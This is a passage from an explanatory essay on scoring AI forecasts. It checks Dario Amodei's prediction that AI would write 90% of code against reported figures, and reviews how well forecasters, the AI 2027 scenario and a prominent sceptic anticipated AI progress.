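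Belief in an AI tool's productivity can make buyers hasty. In *Dario Amodei*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive said that many large companies found Claude Code so productive that they were willing to "take shortcuts" in their usual procurement process. He had just listed legal, security and compliance checks among the things that normally slow a purchase. He didn't say which checks customers were skipping, and a seller has reason to describe demand as urgent. The customers may also have tried the product and judged it correctly. Still, a forecaster interested in safeguards would learn more from asking those companies what they had skipped than from refining an estimate of how much the tool raises productivity.

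A vendor's rising sales don't independently confirm a productivity claim if companies are buying the tool because they believe the claim. Renewals after a year of use are better evidence, because by then customers have had a chance to see whether the claim holds. But the investment that a claim attracts can also help make it true, because vendors spend much of what they raise on better models. A forecaster who rejects a claim about today's tools may therefore have to raise a forecast for the tools available two years later.

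### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Amodei made the best-known forecast of this kind on 10 March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected a world within three to six months in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code." In twelve months, he said, "we may be" in one where AI writes essentially all of it. In his view, programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

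People have often misquoted Amodei's prediction. Fortune (2026) gave the deadline as six to nine months, later than the one he set. Amodei also complained to Patel that people had taken him to mean companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers.

Taken literally, Amodei's prediction had to come true by 10 September 2025. He did not say whose code he meant, and how the prediction scores depends heavily on that.

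| Whose code | Share written by AI | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% of merged code by October 2025 | Roughly |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts used once | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Perhaps |
| All code merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | No, too early |
| Code at most other businesses | About 20% to 40% in January 2026 | No |

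The October figures are estimates by Redwood Research, based partly on conversations with Anthropic's staff, and the last row comes from Fortune. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast after six months. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of what went into finished products. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Fortune's range.

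Unqualified, "the code" most naturally means code in general, and in that sense the forecast was wrong by a wide margin. If Amodei meant only code at his own company, which is the kinder reading, he missed by months. Redwood Research thought Anthropic was more likely to reach 90% in 9 to 15 months. Even that may have been slightly too early, since Anthropic could report only "more than 80%" in the fourteenth month. Redwood's author had predicted that Amodei would miss the deadline, but claimed only a small victory. The author estimated that Amodei had implied a 35% chance of missing it, and had thought a miss a little more than twice as likely as that.

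Amodei was slow to concede any of this. In autumn 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when asked, narrowed this to many teams but not all. In early 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places".

The twelve-month forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong, because "may be" allows for either outcome. Some individuals had reached the level it described by January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had written no code by hand for more than two months. But because Cherny leads the tool, he is one of its least typical users.

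The first of the five steps would have prevented the worst misunderstanding, which was that many people took Amodei's forecast of the share of code AI would write as a forecast of productivity. If AI did 90% of the coding instantly, and coding used to fill 40% of an engineer's day, output would rise by a factor of 1.56. Amodei told Patel that the share of lines was "a very weak criterion" and put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. These are rough guesses from an interview, but they are strikingly modest for the person who made the 90% forecast.

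Dismissing the forecast as hype would have been a different mistake, because Anthropic's own code came close to the predicted share in little more than a year. A forecaster who had expected that to take five years would have been further off than Amodei.

### The record of forecasts since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts by several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

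| Forecast | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
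| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

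Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also thought too much in terms of percentage points gained. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 32% in two years, while someone who expects it to gain two points every six months predicts 10%.

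Todd suggests multiplying company leaders' timelines by one to three, so that "in six months" becomes "in six to 18 months". This rule puts the latest date for Amodei's forecast at September 2026. That fits Anthropic's own code fairly well, but the figures for other businesses give no reason to expect them to reach 90% by then. Todd also derived the rule after the fact, from a period of unusually fast progress, so it could fail badly if progress slowed.

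The record of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that described very rapid progress towards superintelligence, is more detailed and supports the same conclusion. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate raised to about 75% in July. At 75%, developments that the scenario placed a year ahead take 16 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped to write the scenario, so they were grading their own work, and another way of averaging the February results gave a figure higher than 65%. Todd nevertheless counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although most people would have thought it wildly aggressive when it appeared.

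Sceptics' predictions can be wrong too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the blogger danluu checked the predictions of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, while revenue at Google's parent company rose 15% and 23% over the same periods. Most of this revenue comes from advertising, so its growth is weak evidence of whether AI makes workers more productive. But Zitron's errors show that a forecaster can be badly wrong by treating everything a technology company does with AI as a sign of desperation.

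None of these records justifies believing productivity figures. Todd mainly scored what AI systems can do and how much people pay for them, rather than how much more an organisation produces. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. Someone who had stretched the laboratories' timelines for new abilities by a factor of one to three, and had separately estimated the organisation-wide gain from each claimed speed-up, would have done well at forecasting both AI abilities and economic effects.
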